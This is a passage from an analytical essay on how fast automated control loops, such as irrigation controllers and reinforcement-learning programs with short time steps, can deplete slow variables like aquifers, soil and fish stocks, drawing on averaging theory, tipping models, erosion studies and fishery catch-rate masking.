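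Now suppose the heat comes from an oil tank without a gauge. The thermostat is no faster than before, and the room stays at 20 degrees until the oil runs out. The danger comes from the oil level, a slow variable that the control loop draws on but does not measure, and that nobody else is checking. The remedy is a gauge on the tank, because the oil would still run out with a slower thermostat.

Differences in spatial scale can also be harmless, or even useful. *Cross-scale feedbacks and scale mismatches as influences on cultural services* (2015) predicted that mismatches would be larger where the interacting scales differed more. Cumming and Dobbs (2020), in *Quantifying Social-Ecological Scale Mismatches Suggests People Should Be Managed at Broader Scales*, viewed such differences more favourably. They mapped 10,030 permissions granted between 2007 and 2017 by the authority that manages Australia's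 Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, for activities such as research, tourism and fishing. About 72 per cent were local, with a median area of 16.5 square kilometres. The rest had a median area of 99,193 square kilometres, more than a quarter of the park. The median area of the reefs, islands and other features was 0.41 square kilometres.

Cumming and Dobbs doubt that this difference is a mismatch, because by most accounts the park is well managed. A biologist who needs samples of a sponge may ask for access to three or four reefs and stop once she has found it. The broad permission lets her adapt to what she finds and saves the authority some paperwork. Cumming and Dobbs hypothesize that rules should often cover a broader area than the resource they protect, but they acknowledge that the same freedom could lead to overexploitation elsewhere.

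The evidence comes from one park, and Dobbs works for the authority that runs it. One comparison also looks wrong. Cumming and Dobbs give a median of 0.48 square kilometres for the 42 regions of non-reef habitat, but 42 regions of that size would cover only about 20 of the park's 348,000 square kilometres. The comparison with reefs and islands does not depend on that figure.

Cumming and Dobbs measured area, not speed, so their idea applies to automated decisions only by analogy. By that analogy, a controller that adjusts the water every minute could work well under a limit that officials review once a year. The limit would leave the controller free to respond to the weather. But it would protect the aquifer only if it applied to the total water pumped and officials set it with the aquifer in mind.

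### Lagging laws and social acceleration

A tracking gap is easy to confuse with the better-known "pacing problem", legal scholars' term for technology changing faster than the law. The pacing problem concerns the rate of innovation relative to the rate of legislation, and it ends, at least for a while, when the law catches up. A tracking gap can persist even under up-to-date laws if nobody measures the soil, and it can develop with a machine that has not changed in twenty years.

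What looks like a pacing problem may be a lack of agreement. In September 2012 the European Parliament supported a rule that would have made algorithmic traders keep their orders open for at least half a second. Galaz and Pierre report that the rule was dropped during negotiations between member states and private actors. Legislators had identified the issue and written a remedy, but they lacked agreement, which more time might not have produced.

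In his theory of social acceleration, the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa uses "desynchronization" more broadly, for what happens when some parts of society speed up more than others can. Financial markets, for example, move too fast for democratic debate to keep up. Rosa also applies the idea to nature, where people use up resources faster than those resources regenerate. This use is close to the claim about automation.

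For Rosa, the damage comes from processes that depend on each other but can no longer keep pace. The example of the thermostat and the oil tank suggests a narrower test, based on whether a particular loop draws on a particular slow variable that nobody is watching. A farm could have this kind of mismatch even if its managers, regulators and customers all worked at the same unhurried pace.

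## How a fast decision loop can wear down a slow variable

Slowing the thermostat would not have saved the oil in the tank that had no gauge. This follows from a general result, the **averaging principle**, which limits how much of a slow loss can be due to the decision loop's speed alone.

### The average push

In the two-speed equations used for panarchy, let x be the rate at which a farm pumps water, and write y instead of s for the slow variable, the water left in the aquifer:

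dx/dt = f(x, y)

dy/dt = ε·g(x, y)

The function g is the push that the current pumping exerts on the aquifer, and the small number ε makes the aquifer respond slowly.

Röckner and Xie (2020), in *Averaging principle and normal deviations for multiscale stochastic systems*, give the intuition. While x is settling down, y hardly moves. By the time y has changed noticeably, x has settled into its usual pattern. To predict y, one can therefore hold it fixed, let x run until the pattern is clear, and average g over that pattern:

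dy/dt ≈ ε·ḡ(y), with ḡ(y) = ∫ g(x, y) μ_y(dx)

Here μ_y gives the share of time that x spends at each value while y stays fixed. The slow variable y responds to the average effect of x, so deciding more often does no damage by itself. For example, splitting the same amount of pumping into shorter, more frequent sessions does not make the water table fall faster.

A similar result holds for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) proves that if a program has a fixed chance of acting at random at each step, then as the steps get shorter, the random actions average out and the system moves as if a single blended action were driving it.

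The averaging principle holds only if the fast variable settles into one long-run pattern for each value of y, the equations vary smoothly enough with y, and the two speeds are far apart. Röckner and Xie point out that the separation is always finite in reality, so the slow variable fluctuates around its predicted path by an amount proportional to √ε. These fluctuations are about a tenth of the size they would have without any separation if the fast variable moves 100 times faster than the slow one, and about a hundredth if it moves 10,000 times faster.

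An irrigation controller might violate the condition of a single pattern if it pumps at different average rates in its normal and drought modes. *Averaging Principle for Ordinary Differential Equations in a Multiscale Random Environment* (2026) covers fast processes with several patterns and a slower process that switches between them. Each pattern then needs its own average, so the effect on the aquifer depends on how often the controller enters drought mode. *Averaging in the case of multiple invariant measures for the fast system* (Freidlin and Koralov, 2020) shows that, with several patterns, describing the slow variable's path may even require a branching graph.

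The principle averages the action's effect on the slow variable, not the action itself. Suppose water removes soil at a rate proportional to the square of its flow. A steady flow of 1 removes 1 unit of soil per hour, while a flow that alternates between 0 and 2 removes an average of 2 units per hour, even though the same amount of water passes. Decision frequency can therefore affect a slow variable by changing the pattern of the fast one. In this example, frequent small doses of water would do less harm than occasional large ones.

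### A store that runs down

Consider a hypothetical store of 1,000 units, which could stand for water, soil or fish. It crosses a threshold once it has lost M = 150 units. People cannot detect a loss smaller than D = 50 units, and after detecting one they need T = 15 years to agree on a correction and carry it out. Until then the store loses e units a year, after allowing for renewal. Its total loss is D + eT, so the correction comes too late when

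D + eT > M

| Net loss e, units a year | People notice | Correction takes effect | Threshold, if the loss continued | D + eT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 25 | year 40 | year 75 | 80 |
| 5 | year 10 | year 25 | year 30 | 125 |
| 8 | year 6 | year 21 | year 19 | 170 |
| 10 | year 5 | year 20 | year 15 | 200 |

At two units a year, people take 25 years to notice the decline but still act in time, whereas at ten units a year they notice after five years but act too late. The fastest decline they can still respond to in time is (M − D)/T, or about 6.7 units a year. Even a perfect gauge, with D = 0, would barely help at ten units a year, because the 15-year delay alone would use up all 150 units.

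Dividing the condition by e gives D/e + T > M/e, which is the earlier condition for a tracking gap. (D now stands for an amount rather than a deadline.) As before, the condition does not depend on the frequency of the loop.

The example assumes a constant loss, a sharp threshold and a response time that does not depend on how bad things look. Real stores are more complicated, but the example helps narrow down how automation could matter. Automation could raise e by extracting more, increase D by hiding the loss, or optimize over a period too short for changes in the store to affect the result. It could also change the environment faster than the system can follow, which the condition does not cover.

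### Extracting more

The net loss e is often a small difference between two large flows. If the store renews itself by 40 units a year and people take 42, e is 2. Raising extraction by 19 per cent, to 50 units, makes e five times as large and moves the store from the first row of the table to the last.

Automation could plausibly cause an increase of this size. A person who has to visit each pump will leave some off, whereas a controller can run them all through the night and stay just under every limit. When each decision takes less labor, marginal wells and fishing grounds also become worth using. But precise control may also let a farmer grow the same crop with less water, and total extraction then falls unless the farmer uses the saved water to plant more.

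Fishery models often include this kind of reinvestment. Willcock, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Earlier collapse of Anthropocene ecosystems driven by multiple faster and noisier drivers*, used a model of India's Chilika lagoon in which fishers can spend their income on motorboats, which raises the catch and affects the stock. The model illustrates how a more productive method can lead to more extraction, but it includes no automated decisions. Determining whether software has this effect would require measuring total resource use before and after farms or fleets adopt it.

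### Looking ahead by steps instead of years

Reinforcement learning usually gives early rewards more weight than late ones. The designer sets a discount factor γ, slightly below one, and a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its full value. As a rule of thumb, Tallec and colleagues say that the trained program effectively optimizes over a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the horizon is about 100 steps, which is a century if each step lasts a year but only about 17 hours if each step lasts ten minutes. A year contains 52,560 ten-minute steps, so a loss one year away would count for 0.99⁵²⁵⁶⁰ of its full value, or less than one part in 10²²⁹. A controller trained with ten-minute steps would not respond to the depletion of an aquifer even if its designer had included the aquifer in the reward.

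Decision frequency matters here because the designer has shortened the step but kept the same discount factor per step. Tallec and colleagues describe such a program as "increasingly short-sighted" as its steps shrink. This setting is relevant to slow variables because *Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2026) lists regulating water reservoirs among the problems in which decisions may be updated at high frequency.

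To correct this, the designer replaces γ with γ^δt, where δt is the length of a step in years, and multiplies each step's reward by δt. For a discount factor of 0.99 a year and ten-minute steps, the factor per step becomes about 0.9999998. The horizon is then about 5.2 million steps, which is again a century.

However, shorter steps make learning harder. Many programs learn Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s for one step and then continuing as usual. They choose the action with the highest Q. When a step is very short, no single action makes much difference to the total. If choosing the better pumping rate for a whole year gains one unit of reward, choosing it for ten minutes gains about 0.00002 units. A small error in the estimates can then put the actions in the wrong order. Tallec and colleagues proved that the differences in Q between actions shrink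 in proportion to the step length δt and vanish in continuous time.

One proposed method learns two quantities separately: the value of the situation, and the advantage of each action per unit of time, which does not vanish as steps get shorter. In tests on simulated pendulums and walking robots, averaged over five runs, this method was fairly robust to step length in three of five tasks. The standard method got worse or more erratic in several tasks as steps got shorter. Both methods used the corrected discount factor, so short-sightedness cannot explain the difference. The new method was not clearly robust on a simulated running robot, and noise made the results of another task hard to interpret.

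Programs often learn from a stored record of recent steps. Tallec and colleagues also pointed out that a record of fixed size covers less time when the steps are shorter. One million steps cover 19 years at ten-minute intervals but less than 12 days at one-second intervals. A program could thus have a century-long horizon and still learn from less than two weeks of data, during which an aquifer would barely change.

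More recent work has confirmed the difficulty and reduced it. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites several studies in which algorithms designed for discrete steps became unstable at high frequency. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) attributes the trouble to weak learning signals and sensitivity to noise, but adds that long steps can miss important changes between decisions. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) warns that a discount factor close to one undermines the usual proof that learning converges, and gives guarantees that hold for any step length if the system's random motion is regular enough.

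The result most relevant to slow variables is in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (Blanchet, Hao and Xu, 2026), which studies regret, the reward a program forgoes while it is still learning the best policy. An earlier guarantee on regret included a term that grew with the fourth power of the number of decisions, so halving the time between decisions multiplied that term by 16. The paper proves that, if the system behaves smoothly enough, regret need not grow with the number of decisions. It grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of trial runs, though the data and computation required can still increase.

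But their guarantee worsens exponentially with the length of the period the program controls, and they show that no guarantee covering the same general class of problems can avoid this. Long horizons may therefore be the greater obstacle. Each trial run also starts afresh. A program can practise a century of pumping many times in a simulation, but nobody can refill a real aquifer for another attempt. The simulation is useful only if it represents the aquifer correctly.

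A short horizon is therefore a design error with a known remedy, and human planners make a milder version of it. A farmer who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year has a horizon of about 20 years by the same rule of thumb. A longer horizon helps only if the program's data or reward reflects the store. If harvests stay normal until the store reaches the threshold, a program that observes only harvests cannot learn before then that the store matters.

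### Suppressing short-term variation

Many controllers are designed to keep something steady. Ecologists use the term **command and control** for managing an ecosystem by suppressing its natural variation, as New Brunswick's foresters did when they sprayed to kill the budworm.

Suppose a farm's crops need 42 units of water a year and rainfall supplies 40 on average. Without irrigation, the harvest rises and falls with the rain. With irrigation, a controller pumps the shortfall from the store in dry years and lets the surplus soak back in wet ones. The harvest is then the same every year, but the store loses two units a year on average. After 75 years it crosses its threshold, and the farm has one large failure instead of frequent small shortages.

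The steady harvest can also delay detection. If people judge the aquifer by the harvest and first notice a problem once 130 units are gone, then D + eT is 130 + 30 = 160, and even a loss of two units a year ends badly. Keeping a fast variable steady while the underlying slow variable declines is called **masking**, and farming and fishing are the places to look for examples.

In the talk *Surprises from the Inside*, Anderies (2020) presented this as part of a general trade-off he called "conservation of fragility": a system that becomes more robust to variation at some frequencies becomes more fragile at others. He concluded that managing very fast and very slow variables together will be very difficult, and suggested living with some variability and preferring simpler solutions with fewer hidden weaknesses. He asserted the trade-off in his slides without deriving it there.

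Control engineers have an exact result of this kind, Bode's sensitivity integral. Let S(ω) be the size of a disturbance at frequency ω with the controller switched on, divided by its size with the controller off. For linear feedback loops that are stable on their own and respond weakly to very fast disturbances,

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

A controller that halves disturbances across one band of frequencies must amplify those at other frequencies, for example by doubling them across a band of equal width.

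This does not show that the variation moves to longer periods. Suppose a controller halves all variation with periods between a day and a year. Periods longer than a year occupy a frequency band only about 1/364 as wide, so balancing the integral there alone would require amplifying slow variation by an implausible factor of 2³⁶⁴. Most of the amplification has to appear at periods shorter than a day. The rare large failure on the imaginary farm has a different cause, which is that the controller keeps conditions steady by drawing down a finite store. The argument about suppressed variation is therefore strongest where such a store can be identified, and much weaker as a general law.

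Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, argues more broadly that peak performance often reduces resilience and that well-performing social systems tend to be prone to breakdown. His illustrations are conceptual, so they make the pattern plausible without showing how common it is. Smoothing can also help if somebody measures the water table itself, because steadier pumping reduces the noise around a downward trend and makes it easier to see.

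### Changing conditions too quickly

A system can also fail because conditions change too fast, even if no condition along the way would be dangerous on its own. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) calls this **rate-induced tipping** and distinguishes it from tipping in which a stable state disappears, as in the imaginary lake, and from tipping in which random fluctuations push a system out of a state that still exists.

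Their simplest model has a resting point that moves as conditions change, and the system follows it. If the system returns to rest at rate k and the resting point moves at a steady speed r, the system ends up lagging by r/k. It tips if the lag exceeds some distance R. Imagine a grassland with k = 0.1 a year and R = 20 units, whose resting point has to move 60 units in all. If the move takes 40 years, the resting point moves 1.5 units a year and the lag never exceeds 15. If it takes ten years, the resting point moves 6 units a year, and the grassland tips after about four years, when the lag passes 20. A change of less than 20 units would not tip it at any speed.

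Because k is in the denominator, slower systems can only tolerate slower change. A change spread over ten years may already be too fast for an ecosystem that recovers over decades.

Real systems tend to return more weakly as they get further from rest, which lowers the limit. Ashwin and colleagues illustrate this with

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, dλ/dt = r

where λ is the changing condition and μ is a positive constant. Writing z = x + λ turns this into dz/dt = z² − μ + r. It has resting points at z = ±√(μ − r), but only as long as r does not exceed μ. Above that speed the system runs away from any starting point. Yet if λ stopped changing at any value, a stable state would exist there. The linear model, with R set to the distance between the stable and unstable resting points, would put the limit at 4μ, four times too high. A previous disturbance lowers it too. With μ = 1, a system that starts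 at z = 0.5 tips at any speed above 0.75.

Automation could plausibly change conditions this quickly. Farmers who adopt a new pumping schedule one by one may take a decade, while a software update can change the schedule on thousands of farms overnight. This is an inference about how quickly the controllers' average behaviour changes. A controller that makes a thousand decisions a second but keeps the same average does not move the resting point.

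Willcock and colleagues tested the effects of faster change in four simulations: the Chilika fishery, the human population of Easter Island, a forest and a lake. The lake model is essentially the equation used earlier for the imaginary lake, with the same exponent of 8. In each simulation, a main pressure such as phosphorus input rose at a constant, randomly chosen rate. In further runs, the researchers added other rising pressures, random noise in the main pressure, or both. They then used a statistical test to date the collapse.

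The table compares collapse dates when the main pressure rose at about 30 per cent of the fastest rate tested. Times are in years, except for the lake, whose time steps have no unit.

| Simulation and main pressure | Median collapse, main pressure alone | With strong extra pressures and high noise | Reduction in time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilika, growth in number of fishers | 2047 | 2035 | 37.5% |
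| Easter Island, tree clearance | year 1,179 | year 225 | 80.9% |
| Forest, rising temperature | year 238 | year 92 | 61.3% |
| Lake, phosphorus input | step 848 | step 388 | 54.2% |

In runs with additional pressures, between 1.2 and 14.8 per cent of the collapses occurred while the main pressure was rising too slowly to cause a collapse by itself.

Willcock and colleagues also found that when pressures rose faster, systems tended to collapse after absorbing less total stress. They take this as evidence that rate matters more than accumulation. But a fixed threshold in the level of pressure would produce the same pattern. A pressure that rises twice as fast reaches that threshold in half the time, and the stress accumulated by then is also half as large.

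The figures in the supplement to *Earlier collapse of Anthropocene ecosystems driven by multiple faster and noisier drivers* allow a rough check for rate-induced tipping in Ashwin and colleagues' sense. Raising the slope from 30 to 50 per cent of the maximum would cut the time to reach a fixed threshold by 40 per cent. The actual reductions in time to collapse were 9.4 per cent for Chilika, 28.9 for Easter Island, 38.7 for the forest and 29.0 for the lake. None exceeds 40 per cent, so these results fit a fixed threshold followed by some delay. They are good evidence that faster pressure brings collapse sooner, but weak evidence for rate-induced tipping.

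At the gentle slope, low noise brought collapse forward by no more than about 2 per cent, roughly as expected if small fluctuations average out. High noise brought it forward by 12 to 34 per cent. In these simulations, then, smoothing large swings in the pressure on an ecosystem would delay its collapse. The controller on the imaginary farm instead smoothed the harvest, by drawing on the store.

Willcock and colleagues caution that their figures may be worst cases. The Chilika model had the smallest reduction in the table. It is the most complex of the four models and the only one they describe as validated against historical data. More complex ecosystems may have stronger stabilizing feedbacks.

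### When a brief overshoot is safe

Some systems can recover after crossing a threshold, which the store example does not allow for. Ashwin and colleagues note that when a changing condition passes the point at which a stable state disappears, the system may respond only after a delay. If people reverse the change during that delay, the system can return to its former state. The forest simulation that Willcock and colleagues used comes from earlier research on such safe overshoots.

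The imaginary lake shows how much time there might be. With recycling at 1.0, it turns turbid once the loading of nutrients exceeds 0.66. Suppose that the loading jumps from 0.60 to some higher level, stays there for a while and then returns to 0.60. The lake will recover as long as its turbidity has not passed about 0.90 by then. Solving the equation numerically, with one unit of time as a year, gives these limits:

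| Loading during the overshoot | Longest overshoot from which the lake recovers |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | about 13 years |
| 0.70 | about 5 years |
| 0.80 | about 1.7 years |

A run of wet years that raised the loading to 0.70 would therefore tip this lake only if it lasted for about five years. A small overshoot leaves much more time than a large one, because the water changes very slowly just past the threshold. Slowness makes a system vulnerable to rapid change, but it also gives people time to undo a mistake. If every process in the lake were ten times slower, all the time limits would be ten times longer.

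Schweitzer argues that slowing a system's breakdown once it has begun gives people time to intervene, and he describes central banks as having done this during the 2008 financial crisis. Automated loops could also help, since a controller can cut its pumping within minutes of receiving a new limit. In the store example, people would spend most of the 15-year response time agreeing on that limit.

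The lake survives because the loading can fall as quickly as it rose. A depleted store may recover more slowly. In the example with a loss of ten units a year, the correction takes effect in year 20, when the store is 50 units past its threshold. If extraction then stops completely, a store that renews itself by 40 units a year returns to the threshold in 15 months, while one that renews itself by one unit a year, as a soil might, takes 50 years.

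## What the evidence on soil and fish stocks shows

Soil and fish stocks are stores like the one in the worked example, and many were already declining before farms or fishing fleets used software. To support the claim about automation, the evidence must therefore show that automated tools sped up a decline or made it harder to see, not just that a store declined where people used them.

### The warning that efficiency costs resilience

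Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021) warn in *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* that AI in farming, forestry and fishing could raise efficiency but reduce resilience. They searched Crunchbase, a database of technology companies and their investors, and found 1,114 companies developing sensors, robotics or AI-supported analysis for farming, forestry or aquaculture. Farming was the most prominent of these sectors, with substantial investment in China and the United States. The count is good evidence that the technology is spreading, but it does not measure what happens to the soil on farms that buy it.

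Galaz and colleagues rely on ecological reasoning. Land farmed for the highest yield of a single crop tends to lose other species, including those that decompose dead matter, control pests and pollinate plants. It yields well in ordinary years but is more vulnerable to a drought or a new pest. Automation seems to pay best on large farms, which can spread the cost of equipment over many acres, so it may encourage farmers to enlarge and simplify their fields. Farmers who rely on data may also lose local knowledge that took generations to develop and that sensors do not capture.

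Decades of industrial farming, nearly all of it without AI, support the ecological part of this argument. The part about automation is a conjecture, and Galaz and colleagues say only that it "could" happen. They acknowledge that it will be challenging to establish empirically whether AI simplifies landscapes further, because so many other things affect land use. If the farms in a district grew larger and less varied after farmers bought robots, crop prices or subsidies might explain the change just as well. Automation could also have the opposite effect, for example by making a field of mixed crops cheap enough to manage.

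Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) make a similar argument in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment for the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computer science society. They write that optimization by AI could erode the resilience of ecosystems and of the societies that depend on them. They do not measure this effect. They rely mainly on the 2021 paper by Galaz and colleagues and an interview with an expert on food and water security, so the assessment is not independent confirmation. They interviewed six people, two for each case study, and state that the interviews are not meant as primary evidence. They also describe the evidence for large-scale disruption of ecosystems as unquantified.

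The same expert suggested a mechanism that would be easier to test. According to the Jevons paradox, using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption, because people find more uses for it. The expert could imagine AI greatly strengthening this effect in agriculture and leading to unsustainable overproduction. For example, a farmer who saves water might then plant more, and the effect would show up in the farm's total use of water or fertiliser.

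### How fertiliser hides a loss of fertility

Crops take much of their nitrogen and phosphorus from organic matter, the decaying remains of plants and animals in the soil. Ploughing makes this matter decay faster, erosion carries some of it away, and every harvest removes nutrients. The soil then supplies fewer nutrients to the next crop. If the farmer makes up the difference with fertiliser, the harvest, which is the fast variable, stays the same and masks the decline in the soil's own fertility, which is the slow one.

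Simulations of US maize with EPIC, a computer model of crops and soil, suggest how much fertiliser can mask the effect of soil degradation on yields. The simulations cover 100 years on 11,206 units of maize-growing land, starting from soils as rich in organic matter as they were before farming. Crop varieties, climate and pest control stay at modern levels, so any long-term change in yield comes from the soil. Without fertiliser or irrigation, the average yield falls by 79 per cent, from 6.6 to 1.4 tonnes per hectare. With both, it falls only from 8.4 to 8.2.

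The soil at first releases more than twice as much nitrogen as the crop needs, but after a century without fertiliser it releases about 30 per cent of what the crop needs. Maize yields in a real trial in Ontario declined similarly without fertiliser or irrigation, from 4.3 tonnes per hectare in the early 1960s to 0.8 in the early 1990s.

In the fertilised simulations, EPIC works much like an automated controller, comparing what the crop needs with what the soil supplies and adding the difference. The loss of fertility barely affects the harvest, but it increases fertiliser use. Over the century, nitrogen use rises from 126 to 159 kilograms per hectare, or by about 0.23 per cent a year, and phosphorus use rises from 19 to 31 kilograms per hectare. A machine's log of every dose could therefore reveal the loss of fertility, though on a real farm new crop varieties and changing fertiliser prices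 could easily obscure such a slow increase.

The extra 33 kilograms of nitrogen are about a fifth of the final dose. According to the summary published with these simulations, about a third of the nitrogen applied to US maize makes up for lost fertility, but the detailed figures support a smaller share. Adding the 7 kilograms lost each year in eroded soil raises the share only to about a quarter. Replacing the lost nitrogen and phosphorus is estimated to cost between $148 million and $953 million a year, depending on the type of fertiliser.

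The model's estimates of erosion and recent yields are close to reported national averages, which is some reason to trust it. But it leaves out compaction and salt buildup, and it doesn't let farmers change crops in response to poorer soil. It also assumes reduced ploughing for the whole century, so it probably understates how much erosion older methods caused.

These simulations are evidence of masking but not of an approaching collapse, since yields hardly fall as long as fertiliser and water are supplied. Dependence on these inputs grows unseen, much as in New Brunswick, where foresters had to keep spraying to save their trees. The yield gap between farming with both inputs and farming with neither grows from 1.8 to 6.8 tonnes per hectare. A sudden fertiliser shortage would reduce yields more than it would have at the start, but not necessarily by the full 6.8 tonnes, because the unfertilised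 soil in the simulation has had a hundred years to degrade.

### Measured losses of topsoil

Fertiliser cannot replace the soil itself, which also holds water and gives roots room to grow. In the American Midwest, farming has removed so much soil that surviving patches of native prairie now stand above the fields around them. In *Rates of Historical Anthropogenic Soil Erosion in the Midwestern United States*, Thaler, Kwang and colleagues (2022) measured the drop in height from prairie to field hundreds of times over three summers and combined the measurements with historical land-use records and computer models. They estimated an average loss of 1.9 millimetres a year, UMass Amherst reported, or about 30 centimetres over the 160 years since farmers first tilled the region. They put the total loss for the Midwest at about 57.6 billion tonnes.

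*Pre-agricultural soil erosion rates in the midwestern United States* (Quarrier, Kwang and colleagues, 2023) estimates how fast the same land eroded before farming. The researchers drilled two to four metres into hilltops at 14 native prairies and measured beryllium-10, an isotope that cosmic rays produce in quartz near the surface. The slower the ground erodes, the longer the quartz stays near the surface and the more beryllium-10 it accumulates. After subtracting the material that chemical weathering had dissolved, they found a median erosion rate of 0.04 millimetres a year. Rates in neighbouring farm fields were roughly 10 to 1,000 times higher.

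The US Department of Agriculture sets a limit on how much soil a field can lose each year without becoming less productive. At all 14 sites this limit is about 1 millimetre a year, or 25 times the median natural rate. The department developed these limits in the early twentieth century, when scientists could only guess how quickly soil forms. A machine that kept erosion exactly at the official limit would still deplete the soil, because people set the limit too high.

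*Elimination of Intraspecific Competition Does Not Improve Maize Leaf Physiological and Biochemical Responses to Topsoil Degradation* reports a field experiment in northeast China in which reducing topsoil from 50 to 10 centimetres lowered maize yields by 35 to 44 per cent. The paper suggests 30 centimetres as the threshold for normal growth. The table shows how long erosion would take to reduce topsoil from 50 to 30 centimetres if no new soil formed.

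| Rate of loss | Millimetres a year | Years to lose 20 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Natural median at the Midwest prairies | 0.04 | 5,000 |
| US official limit | 1.0 | 200 |
| Midwest average since farming began | 1.9 | 105 |

This is only an illustration, because American soils may respond differently from Chinese ones and a farmer can adapt to gradual erosion. The suggested threshold is also the depth below which maize grows poorly, and crossing it need not involve a regime shift.

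Current erosion may be slower than the rate in the last row. In Science News' *More than 57 billion tons of soil have eroded*, Michael Kucera, who manages the US National Erosion Database, says much of the loss could date from the early years, when farmers first broke the prairie. About half of American corn, cotton, soybean and wheat farmers now use no-till or similar methods at least some of the time, and Quarrier and colleagues note that no-till farming can reduce erosion to nearly the natural rate.

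Kucera's objection makes automation an even less likely cause of the soil loss. Satellite-guided farm machinery did not become common until the 2000s. If the Midwest had eroded at a constant rate, more than four fifths of the loss would have occurred before then, and if erosion has slowed, the share is even larger.

Most of the loss of soil carbon, the main component of organic matter, also predates automation. *Future roots for future soils* attributes the decline to mechanized farming, especially ploughing. It cites estimates that the world's soils have lost 133 billion tonnes of carbon since agriculture began, about 8 per cent of the total in the top two metres, and that US cropland has lost as much as 30 to 50 per cent of its original carbon. The losses vary widely. In one analysis of many studies, the median loss from the top 30 centimetres was 26 per cent, but some soils had gained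 carbon.

Not every conventional farm is still losing soil carbon. *Long-term study quantifies management impacts on soil carbon stores*, from the Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center, describes a 25-year comparison of ten cropping and forest systems in the Upper Midwest, in which soil carbon remained stable under conventional cropping. Soil that people have farmed for a century may already have lost most of the carbon that ploughing can remove. If so, its fertility is low but no longer falling, and an automated system introduced today might not reduce it further.

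### What precision farming has changed

The most common automated decisions about soil are part of **precision farming**, which uses sensors, satellite positioning and software to treat parts of a field differently, for example by applying more nitrogen to one corner than to another. In the on-farm trials described in the University of Vermont's *Precision payoff*, the research team sets a rate for each zone in advance, based on a realistic yield goal, and loads the resulting map into the spreader's computer. The machine then adjusts the dose as it drives. Only this metre-by-metre adjustment is automated in the sense used here, and it has little influence on the total amount applied.

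Trials of this kind measure what a farmer wants to know within a season or two. The Vermont team compares yields, fertiliser use and costs. Its results for 2024 and 2025 differed from farm to farm, and erratic weather made them harder to interpret. Other on-farm trials, covering 17 combinations of site and year, tested sensors that estimate how much nitrogen a crop needs, and measured success by how efficiently the crop used nitrogen. The sensors outperformed farmers' usual practice in corn fields with moderate to high variation, but results in wheat were less consistent. Using nitrogen more efficiently probably keeps some of it out of rivers, but measuring that efficiency does not show whether the soil is gaining or losing carbon.

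*Effects of combined conservation practices on soil and water quality* (Ghidey, Kitchen and colleagues, 2020) compares eleven years of conventional corn and soybeans on a 36-hectare field in Missouri, from 1993 to 2003, with eleven years of a precision system. The new system varied the doses of nitrogen and phosphorus, but it also introduced no-till, cover crops and, on 60 per cent of the field, wheat. Sediment runoff fell by 87 per cent, and nitrate losses also fell.

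Ghidey and colleagues credit the drop in sediment to no-till and cover crops, neither of which requires software, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the variable doses. It also compared the same field in two different decades, with different weather. It does establish that precision farming can coincide with much less erosion, so automated equipment alone is not a sign that the soil is eroding.

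Galaz and colleagues, however, cite a finding that many farmers use precision tools incorrectly, applying more nitrogen instead of less in the hope of higher yields. In the lake example, that would add nutrients to the watershed. But they present this as people misreading the software's output, and it is unclear whether the same farmers would have over-fertilised without the tools.

Even a well-designed trial might not detect a change in soil carbon for decades. Since 2001, researchers at Iowa State University's Marsden Farm have compared the usual two-year rotation of corn and soybeans with three- and four-year rotations that include oats, clover or alfalfa. The longer rotations also replace most of the synthetic nitrogen with cattle manure, so more carbon goes into the soil. Yet AgriNews (2025) reported that soil carbon did not change over 20 years. Adjusting nitrogen doses within a field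 would probably alter the carbon supply much less than these rotations do, so a real effect on soil carbon could be too small to detect. Year-to-year changes are often too small to quantify accurately, according to MSU Innovation Center's *MSU researchers publish 25-year study exploring impacts of conservation practices*.

No field study from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of automated decisions on soil carbon or erosion. Such a study would need to compare fields with the same crops, ploughing and plant cover, where software chose the doses on half of them and farmers chose on the rest.

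Erosion depends mainly on slope, rain, ploughing and plant cover, so a fertiliser controller has little direct influence on it. The controller is more likely to contribute to masking, by keeping yields steady on soil that is getting poorer for other reasons. In the condition for late correction, D + eT > M, it would raise D, the loss that people fail to notice. An autonomous tractor that ploughed more land, or ploughed it more often, would raise e, the annual loss. Schön and colleagues' food security expert expects AI to enter farming in rich countries mainly through existing machinery, so such tractors may eventually matter more than fertiliser controllers.

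### Why catch rates can stay high while fish disappear

Fishing has its own form of masking. The usual measure of how a fishery is doing is the catch rate, meaning the catch per unit of effort, such as tonnes per boat per day. If boats searched at random for fish scattered evenly through the sea, the catch rate U would be proportional to the stock N:

U = q·N

The factor q, called catchability, is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. Under this equation, if the stock fell by 40 per cent, the catch rate would also fall by 40 per cent, and fishing crews would notice.

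Real boats do not search at random. Skippers go where they expect to find fish, and many species gather in dense shoals even when few are left. The catch rate then falls more slowly than the stock, which fisheries scientists call **hyperstability**. A common way to write it is

U = q·N^β, with β less than 1

With β = 0.5, a 40 per cent fall in the stock lowers the catch rate by only about 23 per cent.

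Catchability also grows over time, as boats get stronger engines, better nets, sonar and satellite positioning. This can hide a decline in the stock even if β equals 1. Suppose the stock shrinks by 5 per cent a year while catchability grows by 5 per cent a year. After ten years the stock has fallen by 40 per cent (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) and catchability has risen by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The catch rate is the product of the two, so it has fallen by only 2.5 per cent.

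Growth of 5 per cent a year is fairly high, since long-run averages for industrial fleets are usually a few per cent. The table repeats the calculation for slower growth, with and without hyperstability. In every case the stock has fallen by 40 per cent.

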